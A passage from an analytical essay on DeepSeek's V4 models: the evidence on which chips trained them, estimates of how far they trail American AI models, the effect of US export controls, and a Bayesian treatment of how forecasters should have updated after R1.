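V4-Flash is good evidence of how much better methods and data can help. It used about 40% less compute than V3.2 and still beat it on most of DeepSeek's tests, but it recalled hardly any more facts. V4-Pro used almost four times as much compute as Flash and nearly doubled V3.2's score on obscure facts, while its scores in mathematics and programming changed much less.

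DeepSeek therefore seems to have been right about the cause of V3.2's weakness. Compute may not fully explain V4-Pro's results, because the model also has more than five times as many parameters as Flash for storing facts. But a model that large needs many chips to train and run, so a shortage of chips would still have held DeepSeek back.

V4 disappointed many people who had expected another R1. According to Trivium China's *DeepSeek’s latest model underwhelms* (2026), V4 clearly trailed the leading American models and might not have beaten its best Chinese rivals. Trivium thought scarce compute had driven DeepSeek to innovate but had also limited its progress. DeepSeek was reportedly looking for outside investors for the first time, partly to buy more compute. Liang had said in 2024 that money was not the problem, so either larger training runs had become too expensive for the company or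 it had found a way to get more chips.

### Which chips trained V4

News reports at V4's release contradicted each other. Fortune (2026) wrote that DeepSeek said it had trained V4 on Huawei's Ascend chips, and Tom's Hardware wrote that V4 avoided the Nvidia supply chain entirely. But The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*, citing Reuters, reported a narrower claim from Huawei, that its chips had been used for part of Flash's training. DeepSeek did not say whether it had also used Nvidia chips. Quartz (2026) concluded that no outsider knew how much of the training had used each company's chips.

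DeepSeek's technical report on V4 gives token counts and learning rates for training but doesn't name the chips used. It does describe a test, on both Nvidia and Huawei hardware, of a way to move data between the model's experts while the chips calculate. That test may be where the idea that Huawei's chips trained V4 came from, but the reported speedups of 1.5 to 1.73 times are for running the model, not training it.

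American officials had given a different account before the release. In December, Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) relayed a report, based on unnamed sources, that DeepSeek was developing a model on smuggled chips from Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H100's. According to the report, companies had installed the chips in data centres abroad, passed inspection, then dismantled the equipment and shipped it to China. In February, Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) reported a senior official's claim that DeepSeek had trained its coming model on Blackwell chips, probably in Inner Mongolia. The official would not explain how the government knew this.

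Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* provided the first public technical evidence in November 2026. Training starts from random numbers, which a chip generates from a starting value called a seed. The numbers also depend on how many processor cores share the work, and traces of them survive in the finished model. Unemployment Labs compared these traces with about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout. V4-Flash matched a Blackwell chip with 148 cores, and V4-Pro matched one with 152.

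The matches are unlikely to be coincidences. In a search of that size, the strongest match produced by chance should reach about 8 standard deviations, while the strongest evidence for each of the six Chinese models that matched Blackwell ranged from 49 to 1,385. The method was also right for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their chips. For V4-Flash, the investigators reproduced the match on a physical Blackwell chip and ruled out the one alternative they knew of, specially configured AMD hardware.

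However, the fingerprint identifies only the chip that created the starting numbers, and DeepSeek could have done the training on others. Still, it would be odd to obtain scarce Blackwell chips just for a step that takes moments. DeepSeek most likely used Blackwell chips for most of the pretraining of both models and Huawei's chips for some of Flash's later training. If so, Huawei's statement and the American official's are both roughly true, and the claim that V4 was made without Nvidia chips is false.

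### Running on Huawei, training on Nvidia

*Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reported in June that Chinese chips have been more successful at inference than at training. During inference, each group of chips can answer users' questions independently of other groups. In a large training run, thousands of chips must stay synchronized for weeks, so unreliable chips and slow links do more damage.

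DeepSeek designed V4 partly to run on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026). At the end of September, DeepSeek published Ascend versions of its main software tools, and in October SemiAnalysis examined how a newer model, V4.1 Flash, ran on the Ascend 950. DeepSeek said that by December the Ascend 950 was handling a substantial part of that model's live traffic (TechNode, 2026, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*).

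Training on Huawei's chips is further behind but no longer hypothetical. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* describes a research group that adjusted all of V4-Pro's parameters on at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. Post-training usually takes far less compute than pretraining, and the group included Huawei, which wants to sell the chips.

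The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* reported that Liang told investors that training more on Chinese chips was a major priority, and that Huawei might begin delivering training chips in the fourth quarter of 2026. *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) reports that DeepSeek now plans to use Huawei's Ascend 950 as the main training chip for V5 in 2027.

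Shan and Patel (2026) argue in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* that the two companies work together because DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs" and Huawei has no leading AI lab to prove what its chips can do. If so, export controls have given Huawei an excellent engineering partner, as Brookings feared in January 2025. The controls have also slowed DeepSeek, since its engineers had to adapt software that already worked on Nvidia chips.

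### How far behind is V4?

In the best-documented measurement, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the US Commerce Department, found that V4-Pro trailed the American frontier by about 8 months (CAISI, 2026).

CAISI used a method based on item response theory, which researchers developed for school exams. It treats each model as a student with an unknown ability and each task as a question with an unknown difficulty:

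chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. Unlike in a simple average, success on a hard task is stronger evidence of ability than success on an easy one. CAISI rescaled the abilities so that each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. V4-Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.5, scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times as high. On a task that V4-Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. V4-Pro's ability was similar to that of GPT-5, which was 8 months old.

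According to CAISI, V4-Pro looked about as capable on DeepSeek's chosen tests as American models that were two months old. DeepSeek itself estimated a longer lag of three to six months on standard reasoning tests.

CAISI's result depends heavily on its choice of tests. V4-Pro scored far below GPT-5.5 on three of them: 32% against 71% on hacking, 44% against 78% on translating software between programming languages, and 46% against 79% on abstract puzzles. On the other six tests it was never more than 7 points behind. CAISI gave equal weight to five subject areas, and two of the three tests with large gaps were the only ones in their areas, so those three carried half the weight among the nine tests V4-Pro took. CAISI also estimated the hacking score from a sample of the tasks.

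A critic could also object that the Commerce Department, which runs the export controls, has an interest in showing an American lead. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, the Commerce Secretary called it proof that "American AI dominates", according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

CAISI says it committed to the set of tests before it saw V4's results. It also ran V4 with the settings DeepSeek recommends and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores, which makes a technical mistake less likely. Committing in advance rules out picking tests after seeing the results, but the set could still have been unfavourable from the start. The September 2025 evaluation had already found DeepSeek weakest in software engineering and hacking, so CAISI knew where a Chinese model would probably do badly.

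The best argument for CAISI's number is that two of the tests on which V4-Pro did badly, the software translation and the puzzles, are not public. A developer can train on the questions of a public test, even by accident, but this is much harder with a private one. The large gaps on these two tests suggest that public tests overstate V4's ability, although models may also differ more on these tasks because the tasks are harder.

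Epoch AI compared when American and Chinese models reached similar scores on its capability index. Since 2023, Chinese models had trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range from 4 to 14. V3.2 fits this average, as its score was close to that of OpenAI's o3, released 7.5 months earlier.

Epoch AI found that in 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by only 4 months on average. But the average gap in scores was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than 8 months apart. One possible reason for the mismatch is that frontier scores rise in jumps. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026. The first closed model in Epoch's data to score higher was Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier. Because Gemini 3 Pro scored almost 2 points more, counting back to its release makes the lag look shorter than it was.

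Stanford University's AI Index put the American lead at 2.7% on a public leaderboard. Such leaderboards usually rate models like chess players, using people's votes on pairs of answers. If the leader has 1,500 points, a model 2.7% behind has about 1,460 and would win about 44% of direct comparisons. The percentage means little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. The gap also depends on what people ask. If most questions are easy for both models, voters will see little difference even when one is much better at hard tasks.

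| Measurement | Gap | What it compares | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | 8 months | V4-Pro and the American frontier | Depends heavily on a few tests |
| DeepSeek | 3–6 months | V4-Pro and the American frontier, on reasoning | The developer chose the tests |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | 7 months on average | Best Chinese and American models | An average hides the trend |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 4 months on average | Best open-weight and closed models | Frontier scores rise in jumps |
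| Stanford AI Index | 2.7% | Ratings on a public leaderboard | Says nothing about time |

The measurements disagree less than they seem to. V4 was close to the frontier on the kind of task R1 had been good at, where a program can check a short answer, but much further behind on long or unfamiliar tasks. For most uses that involve real work, the lag was probably closer to 8 months than 3.

### From months to compute

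A lag in months corresponds to a gap in effective compute. Suppose that training compute at the frontier grows fourfold a year and that better methods make it go four times as far. Effective compute then grows 16-fold a year, so

gap in effective compute = 16^(lag in months ÷ 12)

For 8 months this gives about 6.3, meaning DeepSeek would have needed roughly six times as much effective compute to match the American frontier in April 2026. The table shows how the result changes with the rate of algorithmic progress, using the fourfold rate and the lowest and highest central estimates from recent studies.

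| Lag | Methods improve 1.57-fold a year | Fourfold | Tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.8 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| 7 months | 2.9 | 5.0 | 8.6 |
| 8 months | 3.4 | 6.3 | 12 |
| 14 months | 8.5 | 25 | 74 |

The gap in computing power between the two countries is similar. Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds project in Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) that the United States will have 6 to 7 times as much computing power in 2027 as Chinese companies can use, unless the rules get much stricter. Huxiu's article put the ratio at 8.

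This agreement may be a coincidence. The national figures include chips used to serve customers, while the lag compares only each country's best models. A country with a sixth of the chips could match the largest American training run if it used enough of them to train one model.

Comparing training runs avoids that problem but requires guesses about American models. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 7 times V4-Pro's figure, although CAISI rated the two models about equal. If algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for the same performance fourfold each year, eight months of progress would explain a factor of 2.5, leaving a factor of about 2.7 unexplained.

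DeepSeek's methods may have been that much better than OpenAI's, as the efficiency reading would suggest. Distillation from American models would have the same effect. V4-Pro's figure also leaves out reinforcement learning, and this omission could be large because DeepSeek trained separate specialist versions of V4 for mathematics, programming and other subjects before merging them into one model. The estimate for GPT-5 alone could easily be wrong by a factor of 2.7.

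If effective compute grows 16-fold a year, each doubling of the gap in effective compute adds only three months to the lag. A two-year lead, the largest Amodei imagines, would correspond to a 256-fold gap. Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement would double the gap in chips from 6-fold to 12-fold in 2027. If nothing else changed, the lag would grow from about 8 months to 11. With slower progress, the same gap in chips would produce a longer lag, because the follower would take longer to make up the difference. If effective compute grew only fourfold a year, each doubling would add six months.

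### How tightly the controls bound

The Trump administration relaxed the limits on chips such as the H200, but Blackwell chips still needed a licence for export to China, and nobody has reported that the government granted one. The rules later became stricter.

A lab like DeepSeek doesn't need many chips to train a model. Unemployment Labs estimates that V4-Pro took 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell chips for two to three months, although anything from 750 to 6,000 is possible. The same calculation gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for V3, and DeepSeek disclosed using 2,048. At about $70,000 per chip, V4-Pro's cluster would have cost roughly $140 million to $175 million. Smugglers can hide a few thousand chips far more easily than the million Amodei had in mind.

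Until November 2026, American rules also let Chinese companies rent computing power in data centres outside China. Unemployment Labs cites a Wall Street Journal report that about 36,000 Blackwell chips were being installed in Malaysia for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, at a cost of more than $2.5 billion. That is about 15 times as many chips as V4-Pro probably took. The fingerprints in V4 can't show where its chips were, so they don't prove that anyone broke the law.

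According to Rhodium Group, a rule the Commerce Department introduced in November limits Chinese AI developers' ability to rent American computing power in foreign data centres. It also requires licences for chips sent to five countries, mostly in Southeast Asia, where officials see a high risk of diversion, and makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories. The same month, the department restricted exports to seven Southeast Asian organisations, including Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. Rhodium thinks partial, inconsistent enforcement is more likely than consistent enforcement, because the administration fears Chinese retaliation and its advisers disagree.

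The rule could do more than earlier ones if the government enforces it. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas chips, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times (2026), *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Its best model would then be about three months older on average, even if each new model were as close to the frontier at release as before. But Moonshot probably wants the rule relaxed, which gives it a reason to stress the damage.

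The controls therefore made good chips scarcer and more expensive for DeepSeek, but the company still used them. V4 shows what a capable lab can do with a few thousand of the best chips, but much less about what it could do with none. V5 may provide better evidence of that if DeepSeek really trains it on Huawei chips.

### How the predictions turned out

| Reading | Prediction | Result by December 2026 |
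|---|---|---|
| Efficiency, weak form | The best Chinese models stay within a year of the frontier | Held on every recent measure |
| Efficiency, weak form | Other Chinese labs develop methods that save compute | Held |
| Efficiency, strong form | The lag shrinks while the American advantage in compute grows | No sign of it on broad tests |
| Efficiency, strong form | Small companies and middle powers reach the frontier | Failed so far |
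| Efficiency, strong form | Leading developers cut spending on training chips and keep their position | No sign of it |
| Compute | Labs with fewer chips match the leaders on reasoning only for a short time | Mixed |
| Compute | DeepSeek falls much further behind in chips | Probably held |
| Compute | Chinese models match American ones in 2025 | Failed on Epoch AI's index |
| Compute | The lag grows towards two years by the end of 2027 | Too early, but little sign of it |
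| Imitation | The lag stays steady | Roughly held |
| Imitation | The follower seldom reaches a new capability first | Held on Epoch AI's index |

The evidence supports the weak form of the efficiency reading. Moonshot, for example, helped adapt Muon, a training method developed by a group of mostly American researchers, to large language models, and DeepSeek then used it for V4. But the evidence counts against the strong form, because every frontier model on Epoch AI's index from 2023 until at least the end of 2025 was American and came from a company with huge amounts of compute.

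Amodei's prediction about reasoning is harder to judge. DeepSeek reported that V3.2 matched GPT-5 on reasoning tests about four months after GPT-5 came out. R1 had also trailed o1-preview by about four months, so the "crossover" that Amodei had expected to be short had lasted almost a year. But the gap in Epoch AI's broader index grew during that time, and V4-Pro did poorly on CAISI's puzzles.

Heim forecast that China would catch up in 2025, but Epoch AI found that it was always at least 4 months behind. Heim thinks chips are decisive, and the continued gap fits that view better than his own forecast did.

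DeepSeek probably fell further behind in chips. V4-Pro took nearly three times as much compute to train as V3 had 16 months earlier. If the compute used in American training runs grew fourfold a year, it grew more than sixfold over the same period, and DeepSeek's disadvantage roughly doubled.

DeepSeek's lag has looked steady since V3, which fits both the imitation reading and the compute reading. V3 trailed by 7 to 10 months according to Amodei, V3.2 by about 7 on Epoch AI's index, and V4-Pro by 8 according to CAISI. The imitation reading predicts a steady lag. On the compute reading, a doubling of the gap in compute should have added only about three months, which is no more than the differences between the methods of measurement.

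## How far the release should have moved a forecaster

In late January 2025, a forecaster could read DeepSeek's papers but could not know how V3.2 or V4 would turn out. R1 was a reason to trust the compute reading somewhat less but not to drop it, because supporters of all three readings could have expected most of what happened.

Calculating how far a forecaster should update requires mutually exclusive explanations, and the three readings overlap. They can still be treated as competing answers to the question of what will most determine how close DeepSeek stays to the frontier: methods, chips or copying. Here, the efficiency reading means its strong form. The weak form, that a Chinese company could get close to the frontier despite export controls, needs no calculation because R1 all but proved it.

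### How probable each part of the event was

The table splits the episode into five observations. Its probabilities are illustrative estimates that a well-informed person might have given in September 2024, just after OpenAI released o1-preview. Each is the probability of that row's observation given that everything in the rows above it has already happened.

| Observation | Efficiency | Compute | Imitation |
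|---|---|---|---|
| Another lab comes close to o1 about four months after o1-preview | 60% | 50% | 70% |
| A Chinese lab under export controls does so | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| It reports a final run under $6 million for the base model | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| It publishes the weights | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| AI shares fall sharply soon afterwards | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Rivals normally caught up quickly. GPT-4 topped Epoch AI's capability index for about a year, but no later model has stayed on top for much longer than three months. The imitation reading gets the highest number in the first row because OpenAI had shown that the method worked. In December 2024 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it is "(relatively) easy to copy something that you know works". Second Thoughts' *China’s DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race*, the newsletter article that quotes him, asks why so many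 larger labs had not copied o1 first if it was easy. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks told the newsletter that almost all of them probably had such a model internally, and if he was wrong, 70% is too high.

The compute reading gets 50% in the first row because training a model to reason still took little compute. It gets 40% in the second row because a Chinese company could still obtain as many chips as AI systems of the time used, as Heim had said before R1.

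The low cost in the third row largely follows from the size of the lab, so it is weaker evidence for the efficiency reading than it looks. At $2 per chip-hour, 2,048 chips cost about $6 million for two months, so a lab with a cluster of that size could not have spent $100 million on a run of normal length. The surprise was how good a model DeepSeek got for the money. V3 was either near the trend or far ahead of it, depending on the model used for comparison. A low cost is also consistent with the imitation reading. One speaker at the closed meeting of 26 January said that followers needed about a tenth of the compute.

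The last two rows give no evidence for one reading over the other. DeepSeek had already published V3's weights in December, and whether a company gives its model away has little to do with whether methods or chips matter more. Investors would have seen the same papers and headlines under either reading.

### Working out the update

Multiplying down each column gives the probability of the whole sequence under each reading:

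efficiency: 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.0126

compute: 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.0070

imitation: 0.70 × 0.50 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.0123

If the three readings start out equally probable, the new probability of each is its result divided by the sum of all three. Efficiency rises from 33% to 40%, imitation rises to 38%, and compute falls to 22%. The likelihood ratio between efficiency and compute is 1.8, compared with 8 for the absent colleague's automatic reply. The ratio between efficiency and imitation is only 1.03, so on these numbers R1 barely helps us decide whether DeepSeek succeeded through better methods or through copying.

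A forecaster's starting odds matter more than the update. Someone who began with 70% on the compute reading and 15% on each of the other two would end with 57% on the compute reading and still think it the most likely of the three.

These numbers also show why surprise is a poor guide to how far a forecaster should move. The full sequence had a probability of about 1% on every reading, so almost anyone would have found it astonishing. But if the market fall had been 5% likely on every reading instead of 10%, the sequence would have been half as likely and the forecaster should still have moved by the same amount.

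The next table changes one of the compute reading's numbers at a time and keeps everything else fixed.

| Number changed for the compute reading | Plausible range | Compute reading afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Another lab comes close to o1 | 30–60% | 14–25% |
| A Chinese lab does so | 30–50% | 17–26% |
| The run costs under $6 million | 10–60% | 5–25% |

Halving any of the three probabilities would have the same effect, so the one for training cost matters most because it is the least certain. Someone who compares V3 only with Llama 3.1 will think such a cheap model very improbable on a normal trend and may put the probability at 10%, while someone who compares it with GPT-4 may see nothing unusual and choose 60%. Most of the disagreement about R1 in this calculation is therefore about how fast training was already getting cheaper.

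The compute reading's number in the first row may reflect hindsight. Nine days after R1 came out, Amodei published his explanation that a new kind of training lets several labs reach similar performance for a while. A supporter of the compute reading who had not thought of this in September 2024 should use a number nearer 30%. The imitation reading's number for the cost is also debatable. If DeepSeek got much of V3's quality from other models' outputs, 80% might be fairer than 50%, and the imitation reading would end at 50%.

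A forecaster should also make this update only once. Anyone who had already accounted for the November preview and the December cost figure had little left to learn on 20 January and nothing on 27 January.

### One piece of evidence counted three times

In the last week of January, people could cite DeepSeek's cost report, headlines about a $6 million model and the fall in Nvidia's shares. Suppose someone considers each of these three times as probable under the efficiency reading as under the compute reading. If the three were independent, the combined ratio would be 3 × 3 × 3, or 27, and someone who started at even odds would then give the efficiency reading a probability of 96%.

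They were not independent. Journalists took the figure from DeepSeek's report, and investors reacted at least partly to the journalists. The correct calculation, done separately for each reading, is

P(report, headlines and fall) = P(report) × P(headlines, given the report) × P(fall, given both)

Once the report exists, the headlines and the sell-off are each about as likely if chips decide who leads as if methods do. The second and third ratios are therefore close to 1, the combined ratio is about 3, and the probability is 75%.

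We can spot this kind of dependence by imagining that DeepSeek had made an error in its report. The headlines and the share price would have reflected the error, but an engineer who timed a similar training run on other H800s would have exposed it. A matching result from such a test would be new evidence that the figure was right, but not evidence about why DeepSeek could train so cheaply.

### Forecasts from before January 2025

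Several forecasters recorded related predictions before R1. The most closely related came from the RAND Forecasting Initiative (2024), which asked from 7 October 2024 whether a Chinese model would reach the top three on Chatbot Arena within a year. The 88 participants put the chance at 30%. R1 ranked third overall on 23 January 2025, which resolved the question as yes. In September 2024, a play-money market, *Will China be competitive in the LLM race*, gave a 29% chance that a Chinese model would tie with or pass a leading American one by the end of that year.

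The first two rows of the illustrative table imply probabilities of 30%, 20% and 35% for a Chinese model close to o1, which average 28%. The events differ, but the numbers are at least in line with what forecasters thought at the time.

Two forecasters who both gave R1 a 30% chance would have been equally surprised by it, but how far each should update depends on how likely they thought it was under each reading. If one thought the chance was 30% under every reading, R1 should not change that person's view of the readings at all. If the other thought it was 60% under the efficiency reading and 15% under each of the others, that person's probability for the efficiency reading should rise from 33% to 67%.

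Longer-range forecasts were more confident. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave an 83% chance of yes to *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026?* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023), which resolved as yes in May 2024. They gave 81% to *Will there be a frontier Chinese AI model before 2027?* (Metaculus, 2024), which resolved as yes within five weeks of opening. *Will there be a frontier open-source AI model on January 1* (RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison, 2023) also resolved as yes for 1 January 2025. By the standards of these questions, China had a frontier lab and an open frontier model existed before R1 came out. Those standards must have been fairly loose, since Chinese models were months behind on Epoch AI's index throughout.

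The investor Nathan Benaich made the boldest forecast. His *State of AI Report 2024*, published on 10 October, four weeks after o1-preview, included ten predictions for the following year (Benaich, 2024). One was that an open-source alternative to o1 would surpass it across a range of benchmarks (Fortune, 2024). The State of AI Report's scorecard counts this prediction as correct and cites R1.

Benaich gave no probability, and "a range of benchmarks" is easy to satisfy. R1 led o1 on five distinct tests and trailed on five, by DeepSeek's own figures. The State of AI Report's *Predictions* lists 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses overall, so one success is weak evidence that Benaich had understood something others had missed. It does show that an informed person could expect a model like R1 before it existed.

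Forecasts about the general pace of AI give a rough check on whether R1 revealed an unexpected shortcut. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts from a survey, which opened before OpenAI announced o3, with the best scores of 2025. Two forecasts were almost exactly right, including one of 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where the best score was 40.7%. Two were too low, and one, on repairing software, was too high. If R1 had opened up a much faster route to better models, most of the forecasts should have been too low. But the survey covered only the best score by anyone, so it can't show whether labs with few chips did better than expected.

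### Forecasts from after the release

Ideally, the same people would have answered the same question before and after 20 January 2025. RAND's question was open on that date, but it was settled three days later because of R1, leaving no time to see how forecasters revised their view of DeepSeek's future.

After R1's release, forecasters favoured US companies over Chinese ones. Later in 2025, forecasters on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's site gave OpenAI a 38% chance of scoring more than 82 by the end of the year on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. They gave DeepSeek only a 20% chance of reaching 79. On Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, participants gave Google a 52% chance of having the top-ranked model on LMArena, the successor to Chatbot Arena, on 22 May 2026, and gave all Chinese organisations together about 6%.

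These crowds expected Chinese labs to stay close without taking the lead, which fits a modest update. But without earlier answers to the same questions, nobody can tell whether R1 raised the figure from, say, 2% to 6% or left it unchanged.

### Indicators that separate the readings better

A good indicator has a clear threshold and a judgement date, both fixed in advance. The play-money market *By the end of Q1 2025 will an open source model beat* lacked a clear threshold. Its title referred to o1, but its terms referred to o1-preview, which scored little more than half as much on AIME. Some participants had already bet on the assumption that the threshold was o1 when the market's creator chose o1-preview.

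A precise question can still be a poor test of the three readings. In 2026 the forecasting group Sentinel gave a 73% chance that a Chinese model would score at least 160 on Epoch AI's index by March 2027. The first American model above 160 in Epoch AI's data came out in April 2026, so a Chinese lab could trail by ten months and still meet the deadline. Supporters of all three readings could expect a Chinese model to reach 160 by then.

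The thresholds below are proposals. V5 is the model that DeepSeek reportedly plans to train on Huawei chips in 2027.

| Indicator | Threshold | Date of judgement | Efficiency | Compute | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings against several baselines | V5 saves at least twice as much compute as the trend predicts against all three reference models | Six months after V5's release | Yes | No, only against old or inefficient models | Only if V5 learned from stronger models |
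| Lag on tests the developer has not seen | Under 4 months, 4 to 12, or over 12 | 31 December 2027 | Under 4 | Over 12 | 4 to 12 |
| DeepSeek's next model with fewer good chips | Its lag is at least 3 months longer than V4-Pro's on the same tests | Six months after V5's release, or mid-2028 if earlier | No | Yes | No, while it can still copy |
| A first from a lab with little compute | A lab with under a tenth of the leader's compute tops a broad index for a month | 31 December 2027 | Yes | No | No |

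Compute savings could be measured against three reference models: V4-Pro, an American model of the same date, and the best American model whose developer has disclosed its compute. A single comparison can mislead, as the one with Llama did. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* reports that an earlier DeepSeek model, with 16 billion parameters, matched Meta's Llama 2 7B on 40% of the compute, a 2.5-fold saving. V3's saving over Llama 3.1 was about elevenfold. DeepSeek's methods may have improved that much, Meta's may not have improved, or DeepSeek's methods may save more in larger models.

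*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* allows for a saving that grows with scale by writing the compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute, f(C). If the old method needs compute C, the new one needs C ÷ f(C). Measuring f for a small and a large version of V5 would show whether the saving grows with size. The main risk is that American developers may not disclose how much compute their models used. Estimating it from test scores would mean assuming the efficiency that the comparison is supposed to measure.

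**Lag on unseen tests.** In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) measures the lag in two ways. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leaders were at the follower's present level. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to reach the leaders' present level, which requires a forecast. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, scaling01 put the backward-looking gap at about 1.5 months on Artificial Analysis's index and 5.3 months on Epoch AI's, and the forward-looking gap to Anthropic's Mythos Preview at about 11 months. Because the estimate depends on the test and the method, anyone using the lag as an indicator has to choose both beforehand.

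The starting point of the series matters just as much. Measured against Epoch AI's trend line for the best reasoning models, R1 was about 2 months behind at release, V3.2 about 7 and V4-Pro about 9. That growing lag favours the compute reading. If the series starts instead with Amodei's estimate that V3 was 7 to 10 months behind, the lag looks steady, which fits the imitation reading at least as well as the compute reading.

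Early scores are also unreliable. scaling01 used the first benchmark results to estimate K3's score on Epoch AI's index at 155.5, but Epoch AI later listed the model at 157.3. The frontier has recently advanced by 14 points a year, so that difference equals about a month and a half of progress. Unreleased models are a larger problem because nobody can include them in the comparison. scaling01 suspects that American companies are holding back their best models. If so, the lag between public models understates the real one.

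**The same lab with fewer good chips.** Comparing V5 with V4-Pro holds the company and much of its team constant. If the gap in effective compute doubles, the lag should grow by about three months, which is the basis for the threshold. That change is small, so the same testers should run the same private tests on both models. A long delay must also count, or DeepSeek could avoid a bad result by releasing nothing, as happened with R2. If V5 isn't out by the end of 2027, testers should use DeepSeek's best available model.

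This indicator fails if DeepSeek trains V5 on smuggled or rented Nvidia chips. It also becomes ambiguous if American companies block distillation at the same time, because the imitation reading would then also predict a longer lag.

**A first from a lab with little compute** is the only indicator that clearly separates efficiency from imitation, since a lab can't copy a result that nobody has reached. The State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* uses a similar standard for a Chinese lead. It requires a first place that survives routine updates on a major leaderboard of broad ability. Wins on narrow tasks don't count, which matters because K3 already beat every American model at designing web pages. A minimum period matters too, since R1 briefly drew level with the top American model on a public leaderboard in February 2025, according to The Next Web (2026).

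A lab could still reach first place because a stronger rival had delayed a release, and outsiders may not know how much compute the lab used. The result would still be far more informative than R1. Suppose the probability of such a result by the end of 2027 is 30% under the efficiency reading, 3% under the compute reading and 5% under the imitation reading. If the probabilities of the three readings after R1 were 40%, 22% and 38%, the result would raise the efficiency reading to 82%. If it did not happen by then, the efficiency reading would fall only to 32%, because the result was unlikely even under that reading.
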